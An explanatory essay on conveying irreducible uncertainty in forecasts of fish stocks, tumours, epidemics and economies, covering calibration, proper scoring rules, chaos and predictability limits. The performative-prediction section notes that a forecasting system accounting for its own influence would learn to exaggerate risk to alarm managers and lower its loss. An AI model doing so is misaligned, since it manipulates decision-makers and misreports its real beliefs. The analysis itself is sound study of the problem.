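# How AI systems should communicate irreducible uncertainty about complex adaptive systems

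## Forecasts, chance and what a good probability looks like

A fishery manager asks an AI system whether a cod stock will still be above its safe limit in five years. The limit is the amount of spawning fish below which scientists expect serious harm to the stock. For northern cod, off Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada sets it at 40% of the spawning biomass that would support the largest sustainable catch. The answer depends on catches, food, ocean temperature and the survival of young fish, and nobody can know all of this five years ahead. More surveys would reduce the uncertainty, but only up to a point. Uncertainty is irreducible when no further data of a stated kind would remove it. The AI system's answer has to convey this irreducible uncertainty in a number, a range, a phrase or an admission of ignorance. The same problem arises when people ask about epidemics, tumours and economies.

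### Systems whose parts adapt

These are all complex adaptive systems, which consist of many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to each other and to their surroundings. Holland (2006), in *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, described the parts as agents that follow if/then rules. If a certain signal reaches an agent, the agent acts, and the act may itself be a signal to others. Agents also revise their rules. For that reason, Holland argued, the systems rarely settle into equilibrium, and the differential equations that work well elsewhere are only occasionally useful. Studying the parts separately and adding up the results also fails. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, note that "complex system" has no standard definition, and place such systems somewhere between a mechanical clock and a rolled die.

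A tumour is a biological example. Cells that a drug can kill compete with cells that resist it, so heavy dosing removes that competition and lets the resistant cells spread. *When effective anticancer therapies are, in fact, destabilizing the tumor's Group Phenotypic Composition* (2026) describes a pilot study in metastatic prostate cancer in which doctors varied the dose to keep enough sensitive cells alive to suppress the resistant ones. Time to progression more than doubled compared with standard continuous treatment, on a much lower total dose. A pilot study is weak evidence that a therapy works, but the mechanism means that a forecast of the tumour has to account for how the doctor will adjust the dose.

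Northern cod are an example from ecology. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, the stock collapsed in the early 1990s, and a moratorium ran from 1992 to 2024. Around 1992–94, natural mortality, meaning deaths from everything except fishing, reached a rate of 2.5, at which about 8 fish in 100 survive a year. The estimate for 2025 is 0.26, at which about 77 in 100 survive. High mortality has coincided with scarce capelin, a small fish that cod eat, but the department writes that it does not fully understand what drives the large swings. Levin (1998), in *Ecosystems and the Biosphere as Complex Adaptive Systems*, thought it essential to determine how far the environment sets a system's features and how far they arise from self-organisation, a question that is still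 partly open for cod mortality.

Banks that lend to one another overnight are an economic example. A lender that hears of trouble stops lending, other lenders notice, and the trouble grows. Xu and colleagues cite this kind of amplification as a reason for regulators to watch the connections between institutions as well as the capital each one holds.

### From the sea to the decision

A model uses data about a system, such as a fish stock, to produce an estimate. A person or an AI system then reports the estimate in a statement, and a manager reads the statement, forms a belief and uses it to make a decision. Errors can enter at each step, and the steps are easy to see in the northern cod assessment of July 2026.

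Scientists use returned tags from marked cod to help estimate how heavily people are fishing. Catches have risen lately but tag returns have not, so the tags imply less fishing than the reported catches and the surveys do. Fisheries and Oceans Canada left out tag data from 2020 onwards, which made its model more stable, and says the cause of the mismatch needs further investigation. Its projections also assume that capelin stay at their average level for 2024–26. Capelin are hard to predict, and the department acknowledges that the projections do not directly account for this.

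If catches stay at the 42,867 tonnes authorised for 2025, the department estimates a 3% chance that the stock will be below its limit at the start of 2029. The chance is 1% with no fishing and 8% with double the catch. The chance that the stock will be above the limit is therefore between 92% and 99%, depending on the catch. One sentence of the same document describes it as more than 75%, which is true, but a reader who saw only that sentence would think the cod were in much more danger. An AI system that told the manager "3%" would be giving a three-year forecast in answer to a question about five years.

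An accurate statement can still mislead people. The department places the stock in its "Healthy Zone", with a 70% probability that it is above the zone's lower edge. But it has also revised that edge and the limit downward, and it concedes that the stock's perceived status has improved more than the biomass alone would justify. The campaign group Oceana Canada goes further in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026), denying that the improvement reflects a meaningful increase in the amount of cod. That is hard to reconcile with the department's estimates, which rise from 338,000 tonnes of spawning fish in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026. The group's worry about the label is better founded, because "Healthy" here means above 80% of the biomass that gives the largest sustainable catch, and few people who hear the word will think of that definition.

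The last step is the decision. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, expects the new rules to raise total removals to about 55% above the 2025 level, based on a projection that the stock has at least a 60% chance of staying in the Healthy Zone. The group had advised keeping removals unchanged. One of its staff took part in the scientific review, so the group and the rule-makers presumably saw much the same probabilities. They disagreed about how far to trust the model and how much risk to accept for the extra catch. A better forecast might settle the disagreement about the model, but it would not settle how much risk to accept.

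In meteorology, *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) separates consistency (the forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement), quality (it matches what happens) and value (people who use it are better off). Brooks and Doswell (1996) used these categories in their own evaluation of forecasts and wrote that they could say nothing about consistency. Outsiders can seldom assess it because they see the forecast but not the judgement behind it. None of the three categories quite covers how readers interpret the forecast.

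### Calibration and sharpness

Quality is the easiest of these to measure. In the definition of Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004), in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, a method is calibrated if events with a stated probability p occur with relative frequency p. Suppose an AI system gives each of a hundred stocks a 30% chance of falling below its limit. About thirty of them should. (Whether language models manage this is a matter for experiment.)

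For a quantity such as biomass, the forecaster can give a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside such ranges. The northern cod assessment puts the 2026 stock at 2.28 times the limit, with a 95% range of 1.41 to 3.71. By 2029, at constant catches, the central figure is 2.48 and the range is 0.98 to 6.25. The department calls both ranges confidence intervals, but the one for 2029 is in effect a prediction interval. The central figure hardly changes over the three years, while the top of the range goes from 2.6 times the bottom to 6.4 times. The lower end for 2029 is just under 1, which agrees with the 3% chance of being below the limit.

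Nobody can check coverage on one interval, because the outcome will be either inside it or outside. There is also no direct count of cod, so the 2029 outcome will itself be a model's estimate, which may be revised when later data come in.

Good coverage is also easy to achieve if the intervals are wide enough, so sharpness matters too. Sharpness is how narrow or decisive a forecast is, whether or not it is right. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) illustrates this with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round, the computer drew a number μ from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1. The number μ stood for everything a forecaster could know about the current state of the atmosphere. The "ideal" forecaster sees μ and issues the second curve as the forecast. The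 "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2.

Both forecasters' 90% intervals contain 90% of the outcomes, but the ideal forecaster's interval is about 3.3 units wide and the climatological forecaster's is about 4.7. Both pass the standard test of calibration, which takes the probability that each forecast had put below the eventual outcome and checks whether those values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Another forecaster also passed, even though every one of its forecasts was wrong in some way, because the errors almost cancelled over the run. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend checking both calibration and sharpness, and making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

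The ideal forecaster in this simulation has all the information there is, and its interval is still 3.3 units wide.

### The loss that no forecaster can remove

A scoring rule assigns a forecast a penalty based on the outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its true belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the condition as S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q), where S(P, Q) is the average penalty for reporting P when the outcomes follow Q. The rule is strictly proper if only the honest report achieves the minimum.

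Many reasonable-looking scoring rules fail to reward honesty. One such rule penalizes a forecaster by the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is scored as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 30%, but only 0.30 for saying 0%, so the rule rewards misreporting. Squaring the distance removes this incentive. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the squared rule to Brier, who in 1950 was looking for a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs.

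Let q be the true chance that the stock falls below its limit, and f the forecast. With chance q the event happens and the Brier loss is (1 − f)². With chance 1 − q it does not, and the loss is f². The expected loss is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q − 2qf + f².

Adding and subtracting q² turns this into

(f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster chooses f, and so has full control of (f − q)². This is the excess score: the expected loss minus the loss that the true probability itself would incur. There is no f in q(1 − q), so nothing the forecaster reports can change it. With q = 0.3 the sums are these:

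| Forecast f | Excess score (f − q)² | q(1 − q) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The perfect forecast still loses 0.21 on average. A forecast of 90% loses 0.57.

These are averages, so the worse forecaster can score better on a single outcome. If the stock does fall below its limit, which happens three times in ten, the forecaster who said 90% loses 0.01 and the one who said 30% loses 0.49. Over ten independent cases with the same odds, the overconfident forecaster still scores better about one time in a hundred. But collecting ten cases from one stock takes fifty years if each five-year forecast begins when the previous one ends.

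Comparing raw scores across subjects is also misleading. A forecaster who gives 20% to an event whose true chance is 1% has forecast poorly, but has an expected loss of only about 0.05. That looks far better than the 0.21 expected of a perfect forecaster on the cod. Xu and colleagues point out that without an estimate of the best attainable accuracy, nobody can tell whether a mediocre record leaves room for improvement.

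Waghmare and Ziegel define the same two quantities for scoring rules in general, not only the Brier score: a divergence between the forecast and the truth, and an entropy that depends only on the truth. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, derive a matching result from decision theory, though they dispute the usual way of dividing chance from ignorance. They also warn that a model's own uncertainty is distinct from its performance. A model that outputs 0.3 hasn't shown that q is 0.3, so someone has to compare its forecasts with something outside the model.

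### Thirty per cent and "I don't know"

If q really is 0.3, a forecaster who knows this is as well informed as anyone can be and still cannot say whether the stock will fall below its limit. The forecaster should report a 30% chance. This is a fairly strong claim, because it rules out 5% and 80% and implies that the stock would fall below its limit in about 30% of similar cases. The manager can weigh that risk against the value of the catch.

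A speaker who says "I don't know" has no probability worth relying on, and so doesn't commit to any frequency. Fifty-fifty is a claim about frequency like any other probability, and it is badly wrong if the true chance is 3%. People sometimes translate "I don't know" as fifty-fifty anyway, which is tempting because a forecast of 0.5 gets a Brier score of exactly 0.25 whatever happens.

In 2026, Canadian government scientists gave both kinds of answer for two neighbouring cod stocks. They published the probabilities above for northern cod, but did not provide the projections several years ahead that managers had requested for the cod of Subdivision 3Ps, off the south coast of Newfoundland. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Subdivision 3Ps Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2025* (2026) gives the reasons: the model had consistently overestimated the stock, recent projections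 had been inaccurate, and the diagnostics suggested that these problems would continue. The department could presumably have run the model anyway and published a table that looked just like the one for northern cod.

Fisheries and Oceans Canada refused only to forecast the 3Ps stock over several years. Its scientists knew the stock's current state quite well. In the same document, they put the probability that it would be below its limit in 2026 at more than 99% and advised keeping catches as low as possible.

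The manager's question about northern cod needs a mixed answer of this sort. The increase Oceans North describes is close to the department's scenario of one and a half times the 2025 catch, in which the stock has a 5% chance of being below the limit in 2029. The published projections end that year, but the manager is asking about 2031, five years from 2026. An AI system working from that assessment alone could give the 5% figure, state the assumption about capelin behind it, and say that it does not know the chance for 2031.

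## Why more data stops helping in biology, ecology and economics

Another survey this year would do little to extend the northern cod projections to 2031. A survey measures fish that are alive now, not the capelin of 2030 or the catch that ministers will allow after they read the next forecast. In general, more data improves knowledge of a system's present state and of the rules it has followed so far. That knowledge goes out of date because small errors grow, individuals live and die partly by chance, organisms evolve, and people react to forecasts. A fishery has all these problems at once, but they call for different kinds of data.

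### Errors that double

In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states drift apart exponentially, even if chance plays no part. Let δ₀ be the error in measuring the present state, and suppose it doubles every T_d. After a time t the error is δ₀ × 2^(t/T_d). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the most that the user can tolerate. Solving for t gives the forecast horizon:

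horizon = T_d × log₂(Δ/δ₀).

If a forecast's error doubles every month, an initial error of 1% grows to 32% in five months. Halving the initial error delays this by one month, and reducing it a thousandfold delays it by about ten. But the error of a survey is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Each extra month therefore requires four times as many additional samples as the last, and a thousandfold improvement requires a million times as many samples as the original survey.

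*The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015) relates the forecast horizon to the Lyapunov exponent λ, the exponential rate at which nearby states separate. When λ is positive, small differences double in a time of ln 2/λ. If λ is negative, they shrink and chaos does not limit the horizon.

*Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community* (Benincà, Huisman and colleagues, 2008) analysed plankton counts taken twice a week for 2,319 days from a 90-litre tank of Baltic Sea water kept under constant light and temperature. Species abundances still varied by several orders of magnitude. A neural network fitted to the counts explained 70–90% of the variance for most species a few days ahead, but far less at 15 to 30 days. Nearby states diverged exponentially at about 0.057 per day, so errors doubled roughly every 12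 days.

Random noise also drives nearby states apart, and the method behind the 0.057 figure can't distinguish noise from chaos. Benincà and colleagues therefore estimated λ again from a fitted deterministic model and got 0.04 per day, with a lower bound of 0.03. This value still indicates chaos, but small differences between states double more slowly, about every 17 days.

The 15–30 day limit depends partly on the plankton and partly on the size of the starting error. At 0.057 per day, an error grows 5.5-fold in a month, so a 1% error would grow to less than 6%. The real forecasts failed sooner because they started with much larger errors. If a forecast a few days ahead leaves 10–30% of the variance unexplained, its typical error is already between a third and a half of the species' normal fluctuation. Better counts or a better model would have extended the forecasts by about 12 days for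 each halving of the error, which is too little to forecast the following year.

*Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems* (2022) reports evidence of chaos in more than 30% of 172 population records, although ecologists used to think it was rare outside the laboratory. Traditional one-dimensional models, which predict a population from its last value alone, found it in less than 10%. Chaos was most common in plankton and insects and least common in birds and mammals, and errors grew more slowly in species with long generations. About 29% of the bony fish records looked chaotic, but nearly all of those came from one place, so they are a poor guide to other bony fish, such as cod. The chaotic records were also somewhat more predictable in the short run than the others, which is possible because chaos follows rules that a model can learn.

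The way people manage a system can also make it chaotic. Behringer, McLaughlin and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric interactions and feast–famine cycles drive chaos in microbial populations*, grew two strains of *E. coli* together, one of which needed an amino acid that the other overproduced. Over 90 days they moved a tenth of each culture into fresh medium every 2 days or every 10. On the 2-day schedule the mixture settled at about 99% overproducers. On the 10-day schedule the proportions swung widely, and a model fitted to the data was chaotic. The difference between the schedules was observed directly in the cultures, but the evidence for chaos comes mostly from the model, since 90 days contain only nine ten-day cycles. The model also incorrectly predicts that the dependent strain dies out on the 2-day schedule, where it actually survived at about 1%.

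### Luck in small numbers

At the 2025 mortality rate, a northern cod has about a 77% chance of surviving the year. If N fish live or die independently, each with survival chance p, the number of survivors typically varies around its average by a fraction √((1 − p)/(pN)), which is 12% for 20 fish and about 0.01% for 20 million. Chance in individual survival therefore hardly affects a stock of half a million tonnes, but it greatly affects the last few cells of a tumour or the first few animals of an invasion.

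The cod stock is uncertain because the 77% changes for all the fish at once, for instance when capelin are scarce. These changes do not average out, however many fish there are.

*Stochastic Gene Expression in a Single Cell* (Elowitz et al., 2002) measured both kinds of variation inside living bacteria. Each *E. coli* cell was given two genes with identical control sequences, one for a cyan fluorescent protein and the other for a yellow one. Variation affecting the whole cell, such as in the supply of molecules that read genes, would make both colours brighter or dimmer together. A difference between the colours within one cell had to come from the random timing of individual reactions.

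When the genes were highly active, the two colours typically differed by about 5%. In wild-type strains a repressor protein held production down to 3–6% of that level, and the colours differed by 19–25%. Variation shared by both colours was 32–33% in those strains. The squares of the two add up to the square of the total, so in one strain 19% and 32% gave 37%. A biologist who measured every shared component of such a cell would remove the larger part of the uncertainty and still not know which colour would come out ahead. (Whether a record of every molecule would settle it is a more philosophical question.)

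The same thing happens with whole animals. UC Davis' *Bugs in Boxes Shed Light on Biological Invasions* describes an experiment in which Alan Hastings and Brett Melbourne released 20 flour beetles into each of 30 identical landscapes. After 13 generations, some populations had spread across 31 patches and others only a third as far. A forecaster who had watched 29 of the landscapes could have given little more than a sensible range for the spread in the thirtieth.

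The beetles can't be quite identical, although the university calls them that, and inherited differences can matter. *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable* describes experiments in which researchers released 50 beetles at one end of a row of 144 connected dishes. Without intervention, the beetles that disperse best reach the front and breed with one another. In some of the invasions, the researchers prevented this by pooling the beetles every generation and redistributing them at random, keeping the numbers and sex ratio in each dish the same. The invasions in which the beetles were free to evolve went faster and varied more.

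Chaos amplifies the effect of each chance birth or death, which makes populations harder to forecast. Petchey and colleagues simulated a chaotic population and forecast it with a model that had small errors in its starting values. The correlation between forecast and truth began near 1 and fell to nearly 0 within 30 generations. When they added chance births and deaths to the true population, the correlation dropped early and steeply. In real data, the effects of chaos and chance are hard to separate. *Differences in initial abundances reveal divergent dynamic structures in Gause's predator–prey experiments* reports that replicates of a classic two-species experiment often diverged quickly from similar starts, and attributes this to a combination of chaos, nonlinearity and chance.

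### Variants that do not exist yet

Scientists have collected more data on SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, than on almost any other organism, so it is a good test of whether more data helps. Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford (2024), in *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency*, reconstructed the genetic sequences that forecasters in eight countries had available on two dates in each month of 2022. They used these to forecast each variant's share of infections, then compared the forecasts with later sequences.

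The simplest of their models gives each variant a fixed growth advantage. With two variants, if x is the newcomer's share and s its daily advantage,

ln(x/(1 − x)) = ln(x₀/(1 − x₀)) + st.

This model's median error thirty days ahead was between 0.5 and 1.9 percentage points, depending on the country, while its mean error was between 5.8 and 12.0 points. The mean was much higher because most forecasts were nearly right and a few were badly wrong.

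New variants are the hardest to forecast because small differences in s lead to large differences in the result. Under the formula, a variant with 5% of infections will have 37% in thirty days if s = 0.08, 51% if s = 0.10, and 66% if s = 0.12. Estimates of s typically moved sharply in the first one to three weeks of a variant's spread, when a health ministry would most want a forecast.

The United States collected about 2 million sequences in 2022 and South Africa about 16,000. Their mean forecast errors at thirty days were 6.3 and 7.0 points. The country with 125 times as much data had an error only 0.7 points lower, though the two countries also differed in other ways. Abousamra and colleagues ran a cleaner test by thinning out the data within each of two countries, the United Kingdom and Denmark, and the gains levelled off at about 1,000 sequences a week. Below that, more data still helped.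 Trinidad and Tobago and Vietnam, with only a few dozen recent sequences at a typical forecast date, had errors of about 12 points, and pooling information across countries improved their forecasts.

Sequencing more virus samples cannot reveal a variant that has not yet appeared. *SARS-CoV-2 keeps evolving, so must our research efforts* describes predicting a new variant as harder than assessing one that has already appeared, because many different mutations could help the virus about equally.

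Even a variant that everyone can see may have an unpredictable future, because its hosts adapt to it. Barrat-Charlaix and Neher (2024), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of adapting pathogens and host immunity*, modelled a variant that escapes existing immunity. It spreads quickly, people become immune to it, and its advantage expires, often before it has replaced the old strain. Let f be the chance that infection with the old strain protects against the new one, and b the chance of protection in the other direction. If the two strains are otherwise equally infectious, the new one settles at a share of

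(1 − f)/((1 − b) + (1 − f)).

With the example values f = 0.65 and b = 0.8, this share is 64%; with b = 0.5 it would be 41%. But in the model the variant's initial growth rate depends on f and not on b, so both cases start out growing at the same rate. A forecaster could not tell them apart by sequencing the early rise more thoroughly, though laboratory tests of cross-immunity might help. After the early rise, further variants push the share up or down more or less at random. The model simplifies immunity a good deal, but it would explain why influenza variants so often grow as if they had an advantage and then rise or fall unpredictably.

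Influenza also shows that some questions about an evolving virus are much easier than others. After experts had chosen the northern vaccine strains for the 2025/26 season, a form of the H3N2 virus called subclade K took over. It had unusually many mutations, and antibodies from ferrets infected with the vaccine strains reacted less well to it. *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025* still reports protection within the typical range, although anyone reasoning from the mismatch might have told people that the vaccine would fail. Protection against emergency visits and hospital admissions was 72–75% in children and adolescents and 32–39% in adults. In Canada, *Interim 2025/26 influenza vaccine effectiveness estimates* (2026) puts protection against illness that needed medical attention at about 40%. Both papers give early-season figures, and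 protection may have faded later.

It is easier still to predict how often the virus changes. *Reduced neutralising antibody responses against emerging 2025/26 influenza* cites earlier work showing that new antigenic clusters of H3N2, meaning groups of strains that look different to the immune system, appear every 3.3 years on average. If clusters appeared at random, at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in any given year would be 1 − e^(−1/3.3), or about 26%. An AI system can state that chance and the assumption behind it even if it can't predict any of the mutations.

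### Forecasts that change the outcome

Banks, voters and fishery managers read forecasts and can change their behavior in response. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that the relationships in economic models reflect people's decisions, which change when policy changes. A relationship estimated under the old policy is therefore an unreliable guide to the effects of a new one.

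The usual example is unemployment and inflation. In the United States, unemployment averaged 6.7% in 1961 and consumer prices rose by 1.0%. In 1969 the figures were 3.5% and 5.5%. It looked as if a government could buy lower unemployment with higher inflation. In 1975 unemployment was 8.5% and inflation 9.1%. On Lucas's account, workers and firms had come to expect inflation and built it into wages and prices. Oil prices had also soared in between, so these figures alone cannot show how much expectations mattered. But more data from the 1960s would only have produced a more precise estimate of a relationship that was about to break down. (Prediction intervals fitted to the old conditions fail for the same reason.)

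Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put the problem into the language of machine learning. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes once people have seen the model's predictions and reacted. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss when the outcome is z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, where z is drawn from D(θ*).

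The model is the best fit to the world it has brought about, so retraining it on data from that world leaves it unchanged.

In an invented example, managers cut catches more when the forecast risk is higher, so the true chance of the cod falling below their limit is q = 0.4 − 0.6f, where f is the forecast. If an AI system announces 40%, managers react and the true chance drops to 16%. Retrained on that outcome, the system announces 16%, so managers relax and the chance rises to about 30%. With further retraining, the forecasts alternate above and below 25%, moving closer until they settle there, because 25% is the only forecast that matches the true chance after managers act on it.

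The stable forecast does not have the best expected Brier score. The Brier score rewards honesty as long as the forecast cannot influence the event, and here it can. The stable forecast of 25% has an expected loss of 0.1875. A forecast of 32% would lower the true chance to 21%, yet its expected loss is only about 0.177, because alarming the managers makes the outcome more certain. A system whose training accounted for its own influence would therefore learn to exaggerate.

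Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if the loss function is well behaved and people's reactions are weak enough. For the squared loss used here, "weak enough" means that a one-point change in the forecast must move the true chance by less than one point. The number of people who ask the same system matters because it can affect how far the forecast moves the true chance.

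Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of running out of cash if nobody forecasts anything. Lenders withdraw when the forecast is worse, so the true chance is 0.02 + sf, where f is the forecast and s grows with the share of lenders who follow the same AI system. The stable forecast, which equals the true chance it produces, is 2.2% when s = 0.1 and 10% when s = 0.8. The 10% forecast is perfectly calibrated, since one such bank in ten does fail, so an auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would see nothing wrong, even though four-fifths of the risk comes from lenders acting on the forecast. If s rises above 1, retraining drives the forecast to 100%.

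A widely used AI system can make its own predictions false when people act on them. If it tells a few boats which of two fishing grounds will be uncrowded, they benefit, but if it tells the whole fleet, that ground fills up. Retraining on the new data may then send every boat to the other ground.

Shared errors are a separate difficulty. If a thousand lenders all rely on one system, they make the same mistake at the same time, whereas if they made their own guesses, their mistakes would differ and partly cancel.

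Forecasters can avoid part of this by making the forecast conditional on the decision. The northern cod assessment, for example, gave a separate risk for each level of catch, and all of those figures can be right whatever the manager chooses. This works when one body controls the decision, but it is much less useful for a bank with hundreds of lenders, none of whom knows what the rest will do.

### How far ahead is too far?

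Researchers have tried to calculate the limits of prediction directly. One approach starts from entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain the next observation is, given everything before it. Suppose there are N possible outcomes and the entropy is S. Then the highest achievable accuracy, Π, satisfies

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1),

where H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π). For N = 50 and S = 0.8 bits, Π is about 93%.

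Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) made this method well known with *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*. From the phone records of 50,000 people, they calculated that an ideal algorithm could predict a person's location in the next hour about 93% of the time. The figure is so high largely because people mostly stay where they are from one hour to the next. Predicting where they will go when they next move is harder.

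Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2019) reported in *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* that neural networks predicted people's movements more accurately than the supposed upper limit on predictability. No algorithm can beat a true upper bound, so the estimate must have been too low. One likely cause is that standard entropy estimates miss long-term patterns and count them as randomness. Short records make this worse, and an annual fish survey adds only one observation a year, compared with about 2,000 per person in three months of hourly phone data.

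Ecologists more often ask how long a forecast stays good enough. Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *The Ecological Forecast Limit Revisited*, define the forecast limit as the first time at which a forecast's error score exceeds a tolerance ϱ. They distinguish three versions, of which the "absolute" limit appears in the paper's title as "actual":

| Limit | Outcomes used in the test | The forecast reaches its limit when |
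|---|---|---|
| Potential | Simulations from the same model | It is no better than the model's own long-run distribution |
| Relative | Normally real observations | It is no better than a benchmark, such as the long-run average |
| Absolute | Real observations | Its error exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance |

For the relative limit, the usual measure is skill:

skill = 1 − (model's error score)/(benchmark's error score).

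A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and the limit is where skill reaches 0. The potential limit uses the same formula, but assumes that the model describes the world perfectly. Wesselkamp and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on what that model could achieve. It is not an upper bound for the ecosystem, because a model that leaves out chance and has exact starting values would have an infinite potential limit.

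Estimates of a forecast's limit can vary widely even when the population, model and scoring rule stay the same. In a simulated population, one forecast reached its potential limit after 9 generations. Repeating the exercise from different starting times gave a limit of 22 generations from the average skill curve and 28 from the median one. Averaging the limits of the separate runs gave 16, give or take 12.

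In the forest example, how far ahead the forecasts were acceptable depended on how much error was allowed. Wesselkamp and colleagues used a simulation model to forecast tree height in the city forest of Freiburg, Germany, starting from stands 45 years old. They allowed an error of one yield class, a category that foresters use to grade how productive a stand is. On average, the forecasts for Norway spruce stayed within this limit for about three decades, while those for Douglas fir exceeded it from the start. Allowing two classes would have kept the forecasts for three of the five species acceptable until the end of the simulation, when the trees were 110 years old. The "observed" heights were reconstructed from a single inventory and standard growth tables, so some of the error may come from that reconstruction.

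How far ahead a system can be predicted also depends on which variable is forecast. Petchey and colleagues cite influenza forecasts that predicted the timing of an outbreak's peak up to seven weeks ahead, although the underlying dynamics are chaotic. They also distinguish intrinsic predictability, which is how well the best possible model could predict a system, from realised predictability, which is how well an existing model does. Nearly all published limits describe realised predictability or rest on assumptions about a model's errors. Realised predictability can improve, as it has for decades in weather forecasting, with faster computers and better ways of feeding observations into models.

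This makes it risky to use an estimated limit as a reason to stop trying. Xu and colleagues imagine farmers who need weather forecasts that are 80% accurate, when forecasts are that accurate only up to 10 days ahead, and conclude that investing in monthly forecasts would be worthless. That follows if the atmosphere sets the 10-day limit, but investment might extend a limit set by current models. A farmer choosing between two crops might also gain from a forecast that is right 60% of the time.

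If someone asks an AI system how far ahead plankton can be predicted, "15 to 30 days" is a fair answer only if the system adds that this figure is for the abundance of groups of species in one laboratory tank, counted twice a week and forecast with a neural network from 2008.

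## What "irreducible" means, and which data it refers to

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into a part that more information can remove and a part that it can't, often without specifying which information they mean. For example, a laboratory that could count the plankton more carefully could reduce its uncertainty about the tank a month ahead, but someone who had only the old counts could reduce theirs much less.

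### Chance and ignorance in one formula

Forecasters call uncertainty aleatoric when they attribute it to chance in the process itself, given their model, and epistemic when they attribute it to their own lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the coin, but a dictionary will show that it means head. In the standard account, epistemic uncertainty is reducible and aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible.

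Machine-learning researchers usually measure both parts with entropy. For an event with probability p, the entropy is h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. Let Y be the outcome, and let θ stand for the correct model, which the forecaster does not know. Then

H(Y) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ)

total = aleatoric + epistemic.

The aleatoric term is the average entropy that would remain after learning the correct model. The epistemic term is the mutual information between Y and θ, which is the average reduction in entropy from learning that model.

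Suppose a forecaster has two models of a cod stock and thinks them equally likely to be right. The models give different chances of the stock falling below its limit, and the forecaster reports the average. The table compares two such pairs of models, with the uncertainty in bits:

| Chances from the two models | Reported chance | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 30% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
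| 25% and 35% | 30% | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.01 |

The fishery manager hears "30%" in both cases, but learning which model is right would change the forecast a lot in the first case and very little in the second.

### The split depends on the model

Neither of these models has to include capelin. If the forecaster adds capelin, the food supply explains some of the swings in cod mortality that used to count as chance. Part of the aleatoric uncertainty then becomes epistemic, even though the cod haven't changed, because a capelin survey might reduce it, at least for the near future.

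Engineers raised this objection years ago. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) say that modellers call uncertainty epistemic if they see a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (another word for aleatoric) if they don't. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that the labels only have a clear meaning within a chosen model. In their example, two classes of object overlap when a single feature describes them but separate completely when the modeller adds a second. Adding the feature reduces aleatoric uncertainty but increases epistemic uncertainty, because the larger model is harder to fit and needs more data. This makes it a poor choice for a stock surveyed only once a year.

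The same trade-off appears in earthquake forecasting. Guidance quoted by the National Academies Press defines aleatory uncertainty as inherent in a random phenomenon, which seems to make it a property of the earth. *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making* instead describes it as variability from effects the model leaves out, so simpler models have more of it.

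*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) demonstrated this on an artificial problem with known probabilities. The task was to sort points into two classes separated by a curved boundary. Neural networks with only one or two hidden units could not represent the curve, and even with 20,000 training examples their predictions remained more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. Anyone who looked only at the effect of more data would have attributed the excess uncertainty to noise, but widening the networks removed it. With only 200 examples, though, wide networks became overconfident. In another test, a suitable network's predictions became more uncertain as its data increased, because they had been overconfident at first.

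Alamri and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated resource, which may be data, computing power or a richer model.

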